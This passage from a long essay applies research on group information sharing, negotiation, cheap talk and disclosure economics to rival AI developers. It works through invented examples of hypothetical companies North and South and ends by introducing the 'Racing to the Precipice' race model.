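The laboratory experiments also had no contracts. A contract can oblige companies to exchange facts that can be described in advance, such as the results of an agreed test, and this should increase sharing of those facts. It will do less to increase sharing of unexpected findings, which may be the most important ones to share. Contracts also reduce sharing, because companies use them to bind staff and suppliers to secrecy, whereas students in the experiments were free to tell the others everything.

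Nobody inspected what the students held back, either. An auditor could help by holding companies accountable for how they make decisions. Scholten, van Knippenberg and colleagues (2007), in *Motivated information processing and group decision-making*, studied groups whose members were accountable in this way, and found that stronger epistemic motivation led to more systematic thinking and more correct decisions. This alone may not help rivals much, since on the two-motive model a competitor who thinks harder can also withhold information more skilfully. An auditor with access to a company's records makes a greater difference, because the company then risks exposure if it lies, and others have less reason to discount what it tells them.

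In the accident task, members knew exactly which of their clues were private, but a company often has to guess what its competitors know. It may guard a discovery that they have already made, or not mention a danger because it wrongly thinks everyone knows of it. In the second case, even well-intentioned companies would fail to share what they know, as cooperating groups do in ordinary hidden profiles.

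Finally, AI companies are groups rather than individuals. Toma and Butera, following Nijstad and De Dreu, suggest in their review that competition between groups should lead the members of each group to process information more thoroughly and make better decisions. If this holds for AI companies, a race could improve knowledge sharing within each company while reducing it between companies. Staff who see colleagues share openly under competitive pressure might then overlook how the same pressure affects relations with outsiders.

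Studies outside the laboratory bear on only part of this. Hayek, Toma and colleagues found that merely grading students makes them share less information when they solve problems in groups, which suggests that an everyday practice can have the same effect as an experimenter's instruction. Research on workplaces has found that employees sometimes deliberately hide what they know from co-workers. According to a summary in the management magazine strategy+business, distrust among employees and the organisation's culture are key factors. David Zweig, one of the researchers, says there that many companies invested heavily in knowledge-sharing software and then found that people did not use it. Those employees had the same employer as their co-workers and managers who wanted them to share. Rival AI developers have neither, so a common database or reporting channel is likely to stay fairly empty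 unless something else gives them a reason to fill it.

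## Negotiators with partly opposed interests

Competing students hold back facts, but two people can come to see a situation similarly without sharing everything they know. Negotiation experiments test whether opposed parties do this. A buyer and a seller have mixed motives because both want a deal but on different terms. A few researchers have compared negotiators' mental models using the paired judgments common in team research.

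### Why good deals are easy to miss

Suppose a film company is selling a television station the right to show a cartoon. They have to settle when the station pays and how often it may show each episode. In this invented example, the seller gains 8 points from early payment and 3 from few showings, while the buyer gains 8 points from many showings and 3 from late payment.

| Deal | Seller | Buyer | Total |
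|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway on both issues | 5.5 | 5.5 | 11 |
| Early payment, many showings | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Late payment, few showings | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Both sides do better if each gives way on the issue it cares less about, instead of meeting halfway on every issue. Researchers call such a trade logrolling. To find it, each side has to learn which issue matters more to the other.

Negotiators often don't find out what the other side's priorities are. Pietroni and colleagues (2008) describe the usual mistake, called the fixed-pie perception. Negotiators who lack this information tend to assume that the other side wants the same things and values them in the same way, so one side's gain must be the other's loss. Two negotiators who both believe this have a shared mental model, but it is wrong and leaves both worse off.

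Van Boven and Thompson (2003), in *A Look into the Mind of the Negotiator*, compared the mental models of negotiators who reached the best available settlement with those of negotiators who did not. Pairs that reached it had more similar models and better understood both the payoffs and the process of trading and exchanging information.

Negotiators who reach a good deal may have similar mental models because both understand the payoffs correctly. If so, accuracy leads to the good deal, and the similarity is a by-product. Making two rivals' mental models more alike would then help only if it also made them more accurate.

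Van Boven and Thompson also found that practice was more likely than instruction to give people mental models like those of successful negotiators. After ten weeks of practice, people had models similar to those of successful novices, though more abstract. If this carries over to AI companies, their staff will learn less from a lecture on their common interests than from an exercise in which they have to strike deals.

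### Selling a cartoon

The most detailed evidence comes from two experiments with American and Chinese negotiators, mostly graduate students in business, law and science. The first used a longer version of the cartoon sale, in which a film producer and an independent television station negotiated five issues.

| Issue | How the two sides' interests relate | What a good deal does |
|---|---|---|
| Price per episode | Purely opposed | Settles on a figure between the two demands |
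| Financing terms | Opposed, but matter more to the seller | Gives the seller early payment |
| Showings per episode | Opposed, but matter more to the buyer | Gives the buyer more showings in return |
| A second cartoon | In common | Adds it to the sale |
| Expected ratings | The sides make different forecasts | Makes part of the payment depend on the actual ratings |

The last issue shows why rivals shouldn't always try to agree on a forecast. If the seller expects a hit and the buyer doesn't, they can agree on a low base price plus a bonus for high ratings. The seller expects to collect the bonus and the buyer expects not to pay it, so both prefer this deal to a fixed price in between. The deal depends on their different forecasts, so in practice their mental models are compatible. Two AI companies that disagree about whether their next models will be dangerous could likewise promise to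 delay release if a model fails an agreed test. The more optimistic company would think it was giving up very little.

To measure the negotiators' mental models, the researchers first had 48 students draw diagrams of the concepts that mattered in the negotiation. This produced a list of 11 concepts, including price, competition, "win-win" and the other party's emotions. In the main experiment, 294 people rated all 55 possible pairs of concepts from −4 (more of one means less of the other) to +4 (the two rise together), both two or three days before negotiating and straight afterwards. Each two-person negotiation had a one-hour limit, and most finished in 45 minutes.

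Across the 147 pairs, the average correlation between the buyer's and the seller's ratings rose from .20 to .33, so people on opposite sides of a deal seem to develop more similar mental models. But their models remain far apart, since at .33 one side's ratings account for only about 11% of the variation in the other's. Yet every pair reached an agreement, so a buyer and a seller need much less than a shared mental model to make a deal.

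Two things weaken the finding. The first is arithmetic. American–Chinese pairs began at .15 and same-culture pairs at .32, and only 30 of the pairs were American–Chinese, so the overall starting average should be about .29. An average of .20 would require about 70% of the pairs to be cross-cultural. If the true figure is nearer .29, the models hardly converged at all. (The pairs listed for each culture also add up to 157, not 147.)

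The second problem is that everyone had just spent up to an hour on the same task, so a buyer's ratings might have moved closer to those of any seller, including one in another room. Comparing buyers with sellers from other pairs would help distinguish between what people learned from their partner and what they learned about the task.

The initial difference between the cultures is more informative. The Americans tended to connect price and competition with more of the other concepts, while the Chinese treated the tradeable issues and the relationship with the other party as more central. Several of these differences are statistically borderline. Companies in different countries may therefore start with less shared understanding than two companies in the same city, even when both have read the same documents.

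### Who changes their mind

The researchers expected two traits to affect how far the models converged, and measured both by questionnaire before the negotiation. One was need for closure, a desire for a definite answer and a dislike of ambiguity. People with a strong need for closure "seize and freeze", settling on an early interpretation and dismissing what doesn't fit. The other was concern for face, a desire to be respected and to protect one's reputation.

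| Trait, combined over the pair | Final similarity | Joint gain | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need for closure | −.26 | −.22 | −.21 |
| Concern for face | .23 | .21 | .25 |

These are regression coefficients, so the −.26 means that if two pairs started out equally similar, the pair one standard deviation higher in need for closure ended about a quarter of a standard deviation lower in similarity. Both traits had stronger effects in American–Chinese pairs, which started out less similar.

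The result for face is mildly encouraging for rivals, because a negotiator can care about reputation without wishing the other side well. But concern for reputation may produce only a show of cooperation, and the study of the cartoon sale did not test for this.

None of this establishes that convergence causes good deals. The researchers acknowledge that a pair may start to see the issues alike because it expects an agreement. The researchers also did not manipulate either trait, and people with a high need for closure may differ in other ways that make them poor negotiators.

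In the second experiment, 55 pairs negotiated over robots for making electric car batteries, with one person representing an American company and the other a Chinese one. Twenty pairs (36%) failed to agree. Cross-cultural pairs failed about as often as the rest (7 of 18, against 13 of 37). Need for closure was again associated with less convergence (−.15) and concern for face with more (.16). Both traits also seemed to affect whether pairs agreed, and each extra unit of need for closure cut the odds of agreement by 37%. The evidence for these effects is thin, because the test statistics for both traits, read in the usual way, fall just short of the standard two-sided threshold for significance. Participants also had instructions to act out cultural stereotypes, with the Americans being direct and the Chinese indirect, so the experiment provides little evidence of how people from the two countries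 would otherwise behave.

Olekalns and Smith (2005), in *Cognitive Representations of Negotiation*, paired cooperative and competitive negotiators with partners of the same or the opposite kind. Flexibility was critical to joint gain when at least one negotiator was competitive but harmful when both were cooperative. Perhaps two cooperative negotiators concede before they discover what each of them really wants. Negotiations between rival AI companies clearly involve at least one competitive party, so inflexibility should harm these companies more than it harms a team.

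### When there is no time

Need for closure is partly a matter of personality, but circumstances such as time pressure can also raise it, according to a BI Norwegian Business School article on Sinem Acar-Burkay's experiments. If a dangerous capability turned up in a model that was already on sale, the company and its competitors might have only hours to decide what to do. They would need to revise their views of each other quickly, but the time pressure could make them less willing to do so.

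*Time pressure and closing of the mind in negotiation* (2003) reports two studies that support part of this account. In the first, negotiators under time pressure relied more on stereotypes about their opponent. In the second, they were less likely to revise an unfounded fixed-pie perception and so reached deals with less joint gain. In both studies, time pressure affected how people processed information by raising their need for closure. A company that has always thought its competitor reckless would presumably rely most on that belief in a crisis.

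*The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation* (Stuhlmacher, Gillespie and Champagne, 1998) pooled earlier experiments and found that high time pressure made negotiators concede more, cooperate more and reach agreement more often. This result is compatible with the previous one, though they seem opposed, because negotiators can make concessions without learning more. In the cartoon sale, a hurried pair can agree to meet halfway on both issues and never find out that a trade would have given them 16 points instead of 11.

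Rivals also cannot count on reaching agreement under time pressure. Stuhlmacher and colleagues found that time pressure had weaker effects on strategy when the negotiation was complex or the opponent was tough and inflexible. In a later experiment, 360 students in Turkey bargained in pairs over a salary budget, with two competing ideas of a fair split. With ten minutes to talk, 4.5% of the pairs failed to agree, compared with 31.4% with 90 seconds and 38.1% with 45 seconds. The short deadline hurt pairs most when their first proposals were far apart. They had time for several offers and counter-offers, but not enough to close the gap.

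The effect of time pressure may depend on what negotiators want. Carnevale and Lawler (1986), in *Time Pressure and the Development of Integrative Agreements in Bilateral Negotiations*, found that it led to poor deals and failures to agree only among negotiators pursuing their own gain, who became more competitive and exchanged less information. Cooperative negotiators did well with or without time pressure. A sufficiently frightening emergency might make rival companies cooperative for a while, and time pressure would then do less harm. It would be unwise to plan on this, since a company that suspects its competitor of using the crisis to get ahead has good reason to keep pursuing its own gain.

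The argument about emergencies also assumes that time pressure slows convergence, which is a reasonable guess, but none of these studies measured it directly. The cartoon experiment linked need for closure to convergence, but it measured need for closure as a lasting trait and set no tight deadline. The experiments on time pressure did impose deadlines, but they measured stereotypes, fixed-pie beliefs and deals rather than the correlation between the two sides' models.

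### Predicting without understanding

*Incomplete information about the partner affects the development of collaborative strategies* (Chackochan and Sanguineti, 2019) describes an experiment at the University of Genoa that removed nearly all the means negotiators use to understand each other. Two people sat at separate screens and could not see, hear or talk to each other. Each used the handle of a small robot to move a cursor from the same starting point to the same target, 10 cm away, in about two seconds. On the way, each had to pass through a point that only they could see. One player's point was below the straight line from start to target and near the start, and the other's was above the line and near the target.

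The robots pulled the two hands together with a force proportional to the distance between them. At 1 cm apart, each player felt a pull of 1.5 newtons, roughly the weight of a small apple. Each player scored better by passing close to their own point and staying close to their partner, so the best solution was for both to take a winding path through both points.

The 15 pairs formed three groups. In one, partners felt only the pull of the spring. In another, they also saw an arrow showing the pull's strength and direction, and in the third, they saw each other's cursors. In every group, partners settled into a stable pattern and passed closer to each other's points as they practised. Pairs with more information learned faster and came closer to them.

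The groups also cooperated differently. Pairs that saw the partner's cursor moved almost together, which is close to the Nash equilibrium in the researchers' model, where neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Pairs that had only the spring tended to take turns. Each player led near their own point and let the partner lead near the other. The model produces the same pattern when each player plans as if the partner were doing nothing. So taking turns may look like an agreed division of labour when it results from two people largely ignoring each other.

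Afterwards, the researchers asked the players what they thought the partner had been doing, and got no consistent answer. The researchers' learning model explains how the players could manage anyway. In it, each player predicts the partner's next action from previous trials and responds to that, without any idea of the partner's goal. The players had compatible but very limited models, which let them predict a partner's movement but not explain it.

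Five pairs in each group is a very small sample, and the difference in leading and following was statistically reliable at only one of the two points. But in all 15 pairs, people with different goals coordinated without knowing each other's goals. AI companies can do something like this when they watch each other's prices and release dates and adjust their own.

AI companies have less information about each other than the players did, though, and it is less reliable. The players had about 100 connected trials, and the spring's pull always reflected where the partner's hand was. An AI company sees a few of a rival's major releases a year and little of what led up to them. Coordination of this sort may also last only as long as the pressure behind it. When the researchers disconnected the spring, both players soon went back to their own routes.

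### Imagining the other side

When watching a rival reveals little, a negotiator might try to imagine the situation from the rival's side. In one experiment, selfish pairs who did this averaged 296 points between them, compared with 251 for selfish pairs who kept to their own perspective. Pairs who cared about each other's outcomes scored about the same as the selfish pairs who took the other side's perspective.

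Nicholas Epley, Eugene Caruso and Max Bazerman asked people how a scarce resource should be divided, as the Program on Negotiation's *The Darker Side of Perspective Taking* describes. Half considered only what would be fair for themselves to take, while the others first considered what would be fair for everybody else. According to the researchers' chapter, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Perspective Taking in Groups* (2006), considering other people's views makes judgments of fairness less self-centred. But in a competitive setting it can also make people more cynical about what others will do, and people who expect selfishness may act more selfishly in return.

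A likely reason for the conflicting results is that the first experiment contained a trade that both sides could gain from, and imagining the other side's priorities is a good way to find it. Dividing something scarce offers no such trade, so people who take the other side's perspective mostly notice its motive to take as much as it can. If an AI company considers how tempted a competitor would be to break a promise, it may understand the competitor correctly and break its own promise first.

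The main limit on all the evidence from negotiation is that the tasks differ from the situation of rival AI developers. Researchers build joint gains into the tasks and give each negotiator confidential instructions that set out their goals. A buyer and a seller also need each other, because neither gets anything without a deal. Two AI companies are more like two sellers with the same customers. They can do without an agreement, and each may prefer the other to fail.

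Rival AI developers may not agree about what sort of conflict they are in. Halevy, Chou and Murnighan (2011), in *Games Groups Play*, argue that people picture conflicts as one of a few simple games, and that members of groups with different motives often picture the same conflict as different games. One company may think it should hold back if its competitor does, while the other thinks racing is to its advantage whatever anybody else does. If they agreed to discuss "the race", that would hide this difference, which matters more than anything they could say about the test results.

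### Knowing that the other side agrees

Most of these studies do not establish whether similar models lead to good deals or only accompany them. Dong-Won Choi, a psychologist, kept the similarity fixed and varied whether negotiators knew about it. In *Lay Theories of Integration and Distribution, Convergent Expectations, and Motivation* (2003), Choi had people negotiate for points in a task where a trade would benefit both sides. Choi led some pairs to believe that such a gain was possible and others to believe that it wasn't. In each group, some pairs knew that they shared this view and others did not. All the negotiators cared strongly about their own earnings, and some cared about the opponent's as well.

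Pairs that knew they shared a view cooperated more, whether the negotiators were selfish or unselfish, and even when the shared view was false. *Shared metacognition in integrative negotiation* (Choi, 2010) reports the same pattern. It also reports that negotiators with this knowledge were more satisfied and judged more accurately how much each issue was worth to their opponent. Greater accuracy was associated with larger joint gains.

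The pairs without the knowledge also had similar views, so similarity can't explain these differences. A small piece of cross-understanding helped the other pairs. Choi's results suggest that if North and South each wrongly believe that the other doesn't care about the risk, correcting this mistake could make them more cooperative without changing what either thinks about the risk.

Some experimental evidence suggests that shared understanding itself improves the outcomes of negotiations. *Shared cognition as a product of, and precursor to, shared identity* (2007) describes three experiments on negotiations among several parties. In one, the researchers created shared understanding directly, and the parties reached better joint outcomes. But it worked by making the negotiators identify more strongly with the group. In another, identifying with the group also produced shared understanding.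 Researchers at different AI companies may well think of themselves as one profession, but their employers have less reason to encourage this, and the people who decide on release dates are often not researchers.

Companies also negotiate through teams, which tend to trust each other less than individuals do. In four face-to-face studies reported in *Setting the stage for negotiations*, Swaab, Lount and colleagues tried to counter this by having teams first hold a structured discussion of goals both sides shared. They report that this built trust and helped the teams reach better deals. It seems worth trying among AI companies, since it takes an afternoon and no one has to disclose a secret.

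In Choi's experiments, however, the experimenter had arranged for the two negotiators to hold the same view, so what they believed about each other was true. Rival AI developers have to find out from each other whether they agree, and a company would have good reason to say it takes the danger as seriously as its competitor does even if it didn't.

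## What a rival can credibly tell you

Economists call a statement like this cheap talk, a message that the sender can send without giving anything up and that the receiver cannot check. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, cheap talk is worthless, and Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, notes that both sides do just as well without talking. If two sides want exactly the same thing, the sender can tell the truth and the receiver can believe it. Rival AI developers have mixed motives, so they fall between these two cases. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much one side can tell the other in such situations.

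### Why a vague claim can be more credible than an exact one

Suppose South has learned from its own experiments how near it is to a dangerous capability, measured by a value *m* from 0 (far off) to 1 (already there). North builds similar models but knows only that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After hearing from South, North chooses a level of caution *y* on the same scale, for instance by deciding how long to test its next model.

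North wants its caution to match the danger, so that *y* = *m*. South doesn't want North to cause a disaster either, but it wins customers while North is testing, so it would like *y* = *m* + *b*, where *b* is South's bias. In the version of the model in *Module 4* (Jiang, 2025), North loses (*y* − *m*)² and South loses (*y* − *m* − *b*)². Both companies know these formulas and the size of *b*.

Let *b* be 0.05, and suppose North takes exact reports at face value. If the true value is 0.40, South wants North to choose 0.45, so it reports 0.45. North can work this out and subtract 0.05 from every report, but then South will add 0.10, and the adjustments continue without end. As long as North responds to every small difference between reports, South can get it to choose exactly the action South prefers, which is always 0.05 too high.

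Now suppose South can only say "low", "middle" or "high", and North responds to each word with the average of the values it covers. To exaggerate, South has to jump a whole category, and this may make North more cautious than even South wants. The categories work if a company exactly on a boundary is indifferent between the two neighbouring words. If *a*ᵢ is a boundary, the action South wants there, *a*ᵢ + *b*, must lie halfway between the midpoints of the categories on either side:

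*a*ᵢ + *b* = ½ [(*a*ᵢ₋₁ + *a*ᵢ)/2 + (*a*ᵢ + *a*ᵢ₊₁)/2]

This rearranges to *a*ᵢ₊₁ − *a*ᵢ = (*a*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ₋₁) + 4*b*, so each category is 4*b* wider than the one below it. The widths of *N* categories add up to *N* times the first width plus 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, and this total must equal 1. The first width must be positive, so *N* categories are possible only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1.

For *b* = 0.05, the left side is 0.6 with three categories and 1.2 with four, so South has at most three distinguishable messages. The first category has width (1 − 0.6)/3, or about 0.13, and each later one is 0.2 wider than the one before.

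| South's message | True value | North's caution |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Middle | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| High | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

If South is at 0.20, it would like North to choose 0.25. If South says "middle", North chooses 0.30, which is close. If it says "high", North chooses 0.73, which is far more caution than even South wants. So South truthfully says "middle".

The number of messages depends heavily on the bias. The last column below is the square root of North's average squared error, which is 1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3 by Jiang's formula.

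| South's bias | Most messages possible | North's typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.29 |

When *b* reaches 0.25, a second category would have zero width, so South has only a single message to send and North learns nothing from it. Even with a bias of 0.05, North's error is less than half what it would be if it ignored South, which is better than one might expect from a competitor's unchecked claims.

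South's messages are most precise when it admits there is little danger, because this goes against its interest. By contrast, "high" covers more than half the scale. A developer talking to a regulator usually wants less caution. In that case, its admissions of serious danger can be quite specific, but the regulator learns little from its claims of safety.

The pattern also matters for anyone designing a common scale of danger levels, because a company with a known bias will sometimes misreport its level if the levels are equally wide. Suppose the industry agrees on four such levels, and North assumes the middle of whichever level South reports. If South's true value is between 0.20 and 0.25, it would claim the second level instead of the first, and the same would happen just below each of the other boundaries. About a fifth of the companies that belong in each of the three lower levels would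 report the next one up.

This hurts South too. If North could rely on exact reports, South's average loss would be *b*², or 0.0025. With three messages it is about 0.018, seven times as much. So before it knows its own results, even a company that intends to exaggerate would prefer a system that stopped it from doing so.

A comparison can be credible even when a rating of either thing alone would not be. Wolitzky describes an example by Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh in which a salesman offers two goods. The value of each to the buyer is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The buyer will take at most one, and the salesman gains the same from selling either. The buyer can't trust the salesman's praise but can trust him about which good is better, because he has no reason to lie about that. Hearing this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. By the same reasoning, if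 South wants North to be as worried as possible but doesn't care what North worries about, North can trust South about which of two dangers is worse. Wolitzky questions how robust such results are, since even a slight preference between the two goods might determine what the salesman says.

### When North can check

This changes when South's claims are verifiable, meaning that the receiver, or someone it trusts, can check whether they are true. South can then keep quiet or be vague, but it cannot lie. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a box that holds up to 100 apples. If the seller puts no label on it, buyers conclude that it is empty, because a seller with three apples would have written "at least three". If the seller writes "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six. The seller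 therefore does best by printing the exact number. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who can conceal data but can't falsify it. The buyer treats any gap with "extreme skepticism", so the salesman discloses everything.

Suppose AI companies' safety scores are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, each company knows its own score, and all want to look safe. If only companies above 80 publish, the silent ones average 40, so a company with a score of 60 would look safer by publishing. Once every company above 40 publishes, the silent ones average 20, and those between 20 and 40 want to publish too. This continues until only the worst company has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this unravelling. It requires no goodwill between the companies and no rule forcing them to publish, so if it worked reliably, rivals could learn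 a great deal about each other without trust.

In practice, companies withhold a lot, and two papers from the 1980s offer explanations. In the first, by Robert Verrecchia (1983), a company loses something by disclosing. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* gives the condition for a company whose score, *T*, puts it on the threshold between publishing and silence. Publishing is worth *T* − *c* to that company, where *c* is the loss, and silence is worth the average score of the silent companies, which is *T*/2 when all scores from 0 to 100 are equally likely. Setting the two equal gives *T* = 2*c*. If the loss is equivalent to 10 points, perhaps because publishing a score reveals how the model was trained, companies scoring below 20 stay silent. If it is 25 points, half of the companies stay silent, and at 50 nobody publishes.

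Better tests should help somewhat. Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, reports Verrecchia's later finding that the threshold falls as the information becomes more precise, because withholding a precise result harms the company more.

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) gives the second explanation, which does not depend on any cost. Outsiders may not know whether a company has a result. If a company without one cannot prove that it has none, a company with a bad result can pass as one that never ran the test. With scores from 0 to 100, Smith's formula gives a threshold of 100√*p*/(1 + √*p*), where *p* is the probability that a company has no result. If a quarter of companies have no result, those that do have one hide any score below 33. Even if only one in 100 has no result, companies hide scores below 9.

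This seems the better description of safety tests on unreleased models, because outsiders rarely know which tests a developer has run. It also suggests a modest remedy, which is to require every company to run a particular test by a particular date and be able to show that it did. Even if companies didn't have to publish the results, they could no longer explain their silence by saying they hadn't run the test. They could still hide results from tests that nobody else had thought of.

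Unravelling also requires everyone to agree on which results are good news, and this requirement is harder to meet. A high score on a capability test may please investors, alarm a regulator and prompt competitors to work faster, so a company's silence could mean that the score was high or low. Smith describes a model by Alfred Wagenhofer (1990) in which good news may lead another party to harm the company, and in some outcomes the company discloses only middling results.

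Many claims about AI are also hard to verify. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which is easy to check, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. The claim "our model is safe" is more like the doctor's. Grossman's answer for such cases is a warranty. A buyer can't easily check how well a car is built but can see when it breaks down, so a seller who refuses to cover breakdowns reveals that the car is poor. An AI developer could likewise promise to pay for specified kinds of harm. That promise would be informative about ordinary failures, but much less informative about a disaster too large for the company to pay for.

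### Which facts competitors gain by pooling

North and South may do better if they agree in advance to exchange certain facts. Economists have studied such agreements since the early 1980s for firms that sell similar products. Whether exchanging a fact helps the firms depends on what a competitor learns from it and how the competitor will use it.

Suppose both companies have to decide how much to produce, and South learns that demand will be high. If South tells North, North will also produce more and prices will fall, so South keeps quiet. If the companies compete by setting prices instead, South wants North to know, because North will then charge more and South can too. Vives (1984), in *Duopoly information equilibrium*, shows that two such price-setters each do best to share what they know about demand, whatever the other does, and that two quantity-setters do best to withhold it.

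Facts about a single company work differently. Li (1985), in *Cournot oligopoly with information sharing*, finds that quantity-setting firms reveal everything about firm-specific matters and nothing about matters common to all of them. If South proves that its costs are low, North expects South to produce a lot and cuts back. (With price-setting firms the incentive to share cost information reverses.)

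Michael Raith brought these cases together in *A General Model of Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (1993), published as an article in 1996. In *Information sharing in oligopoly*, Currarini and Feri treat the findings of Vives and of Esther Gal-Or (1985) as special cases of Raith's, which they explain through two effects. A company gains when rivals learn more about *its* position, because they adjust to it. When rivals learn more about *their own* position, the company gains if it wants them to move in the same direction as itself, and loses if their expansion comes at its expense.

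Like the quantity-setters, AI companies in a race would each like the others to invest less. They should therefore be more willing to reveal a release date than to reveal that a new training method works well, because news about the method would tell competitors about their own prospects. A safety finding, such as that a certain method produces models that hide their abilities, would do the same. But a rival's accident could also damage the company that made the finding, and the economic models of Vives, Li and Raith don't include such accidents. In an invented example, a warning from South makes an accident at North 1 percentage point less likely, and the accident would cost South $20 billion, so the warning is worth $200 million to South. If the warning also saves North a failed training run, and this costs South $300 million in lost advantage, South will say nothing, although the two companies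 together may be better off if it speaks.

A quid pro quo agreement gives a company more reason to share, because if it withholds its own facts it also loses everyone else's. For facts common to the whole industry, Currarini and Feri report that pooling is profitable if ε/δ < 2/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of firms. The ratio ε/δ measures how closely their products substitute for one another, up to 1 for identical products. Pooling is profitable for two firms if the ratio is below 0.67, but for five it must be below 0.33. The condition never holds for identical products, which fits Clarke's (1983) earlier finding that firms have no mutual incentive to share across the industry unless they may also cooperate on strategy afterwards. Competition authorities thus have some reason to be suspicious when close competitors exchange commercial data. Clarke adds that society does best when firms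 share what they know and still compete.

Small groups of firms can share information even when a whole industry cannot. Two firms that exchange what they know may learn something about what outsiders believe, without the outsiders learning anything in return. Currarini and Feri show that such pairs can form even when products are identical. These exchanges help little if the danger comes from a company left out of them.

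In most of these models, firms commit themselves before they know what they will find. That is probably the right time for AI companies to commit too, because a company that already has a valuable or embarrassing result has a reason to stay out.

Companies that pool their findings can also end up putting less effort into looking for new ones. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) examined this problem in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, after the US government had encouraged firms to share such information. Sharing can improve a firm's security, but it also tempts the firm to free-ride on what others discover. Suppose finding a flaw costs a company 3 and knowing about it is worth 5. A company on its own will look for the flaw and gain 2. If North and South share every discovery, each would rather wait for the other to look and gain 5 at no cost, so both may wait. An agreement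 to share findings may therefore also have to settle who does the testing.

### Dealing with the same rival again

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the sender reports only once and faces no later consequences for a false report. AI companies interact repeatedly, which could make a large difference, judging by the model's figures. Suppose North believes South's exact reports until it catches South in a lie, and from then on believes only the three coarse messages. With a bias of 0.05, a lie leaves South better off by 0.0025 once, while losing North's trust leaves it worse off by about 0.016 on average in every later round. If North always discovers the truth before the next report, South does better by being honest whenever the chance of another round is above about 14%. If North catches only one lie in ten, that chance must be above about 61%.

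Reputation can support exact reports between rivals, but only if someone later finds out what was true. A release date is easy to check, but a claim to have been close to a dangerous capability is much harder, because a company that then changed course may never reach it.

Evidence from ordinary companies suggests that reputation has some effect. According to Smith, managers disclose bad news more often than standard models of voluntary disclosure can explain, perhaps to seem forthcoming or to avoid lawsuits. They also frequently black out parts of the contracts they must file with the US securities regulator, so a company can be open about its earnings while keeping secret anything a competitor could use.

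### More than one source, and more than one listener

North may be able to ask a second company. If both companies know the true value, North can in principle respond to any disagreement between them with an action that both would hate, so neither gains by lying alone. Wolitzky calls this shooting the senders. In reality, two honest companies may run the same test and get different results, and North would punish them for it. Lu (2017), in *Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games*, looks for outcomes that survive when senders may observe the truth imperfectly, and finds that North would again learn only which interval the value falls in. Lu's analysis favours consulting senders with small and opposite biases. A regulator who wants to know how dangerous a model is might therefore ask both its developer and a competitor, who will tend to err in opposite directions. Asking five developers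 about the industry as a whole would help less, since all five may want the same lenient rules.

A public statement also reaches several audiences at once. Jiang describes a model by Frank Gigler (1994) in which a manager wants to give investors good news and competitors bad news. An exaggeration that helps the manager with one audience hurts with the other, so the manager's statements can carry some information, again as ranges. AI companies are in much the same position when they describe their progress to investors and regulators in one announcement.

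### What the two sides must already understand

In the model, North knows South's bias exactly. Suppose the true bias is 0.05 but North believes it is 0.25. North will then ignore everything South says and lose three usable messages because of a false belief about South's motives. The fixed-pie perception is a similar mistake among negotiators. North needs cross-understanding of South's interests to correct its belief.

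Some messages are believable even when the sender's motives are in doubt. John Morgan and Phillip Stocken (2003), whose work Jiang summarises, studied stock analysts who may or may not want to push up a share price. Investors can believe such an analyst's bad news but can't fully believe the good news. Similarly, if North is unsure whether South is sincere about safety or merely wants to slow North down, North can still believe South's report that a feared danger has turned out to be small.

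The case is harder when South does not know its own interests. Crawford and Sobel assume that the sender knows what it wants the receiver to do for every value of *m*. A company that has just discovered a new danger may not know whether it would gain if North slowed down, and its researchers and sales staff may disagree. There is then no fixed *b* to use in the calculation. Conversation might help the company form a view of its interests, which is more like a team's planning meeting than like sending a signal.

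The model also assumes that the two companies share a vocabulary. North knows that "middle" means 0.13 to 0.47, but the model doesn't explain how they came to agree on this, and they might fail to agree. There is always another equilibrium, which economists call babbling, in which North ignores South's words and South, knowing this, chooses them at random. Neither company can do better by changing its behavior alone. Crawford and Sobel show, under fairly general conditions, that before South learns its result both companies prefer the equilibrium with the most messages, but they have to coordinate on it.

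Team researchers think people have to build agreement on what terms mean. Rivals have good reason to build it too, since each loses if "close to a dangerous capability" means one thing at North and another at South. With a bias of 0.05, work on common definitions could take them from no usable messages to three. To get a fourth, they would have to bring their interests closer together or find a way to check each other's claims.

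## Models and games of an AI race

Suppose North could see for itself exactly how advanced South's research is. Such knowledge would almost certainly help a team, but it might not help in a race, because if North found South close behind, it might skip a safety test to stay ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this worry into a short mathematical model, which is still the clearest argument for keeping rivals from knowing each other's progress.

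### A race in which ignorance is safest

In the model, each team starts with a random capability, *c*, between 0 and *µ*. It then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score in the race is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability *s*, where *s* is the winner's safety level, and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, regardless of the other teams' precautions.

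A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When *µ* is large, capability mostly decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on safety.

Armstrong and colleagues work out the Nash equilibrium under three conditions. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In the second, each team knows only its own. In the third, every team knows everyone's. Take two teams, North and South, with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2.

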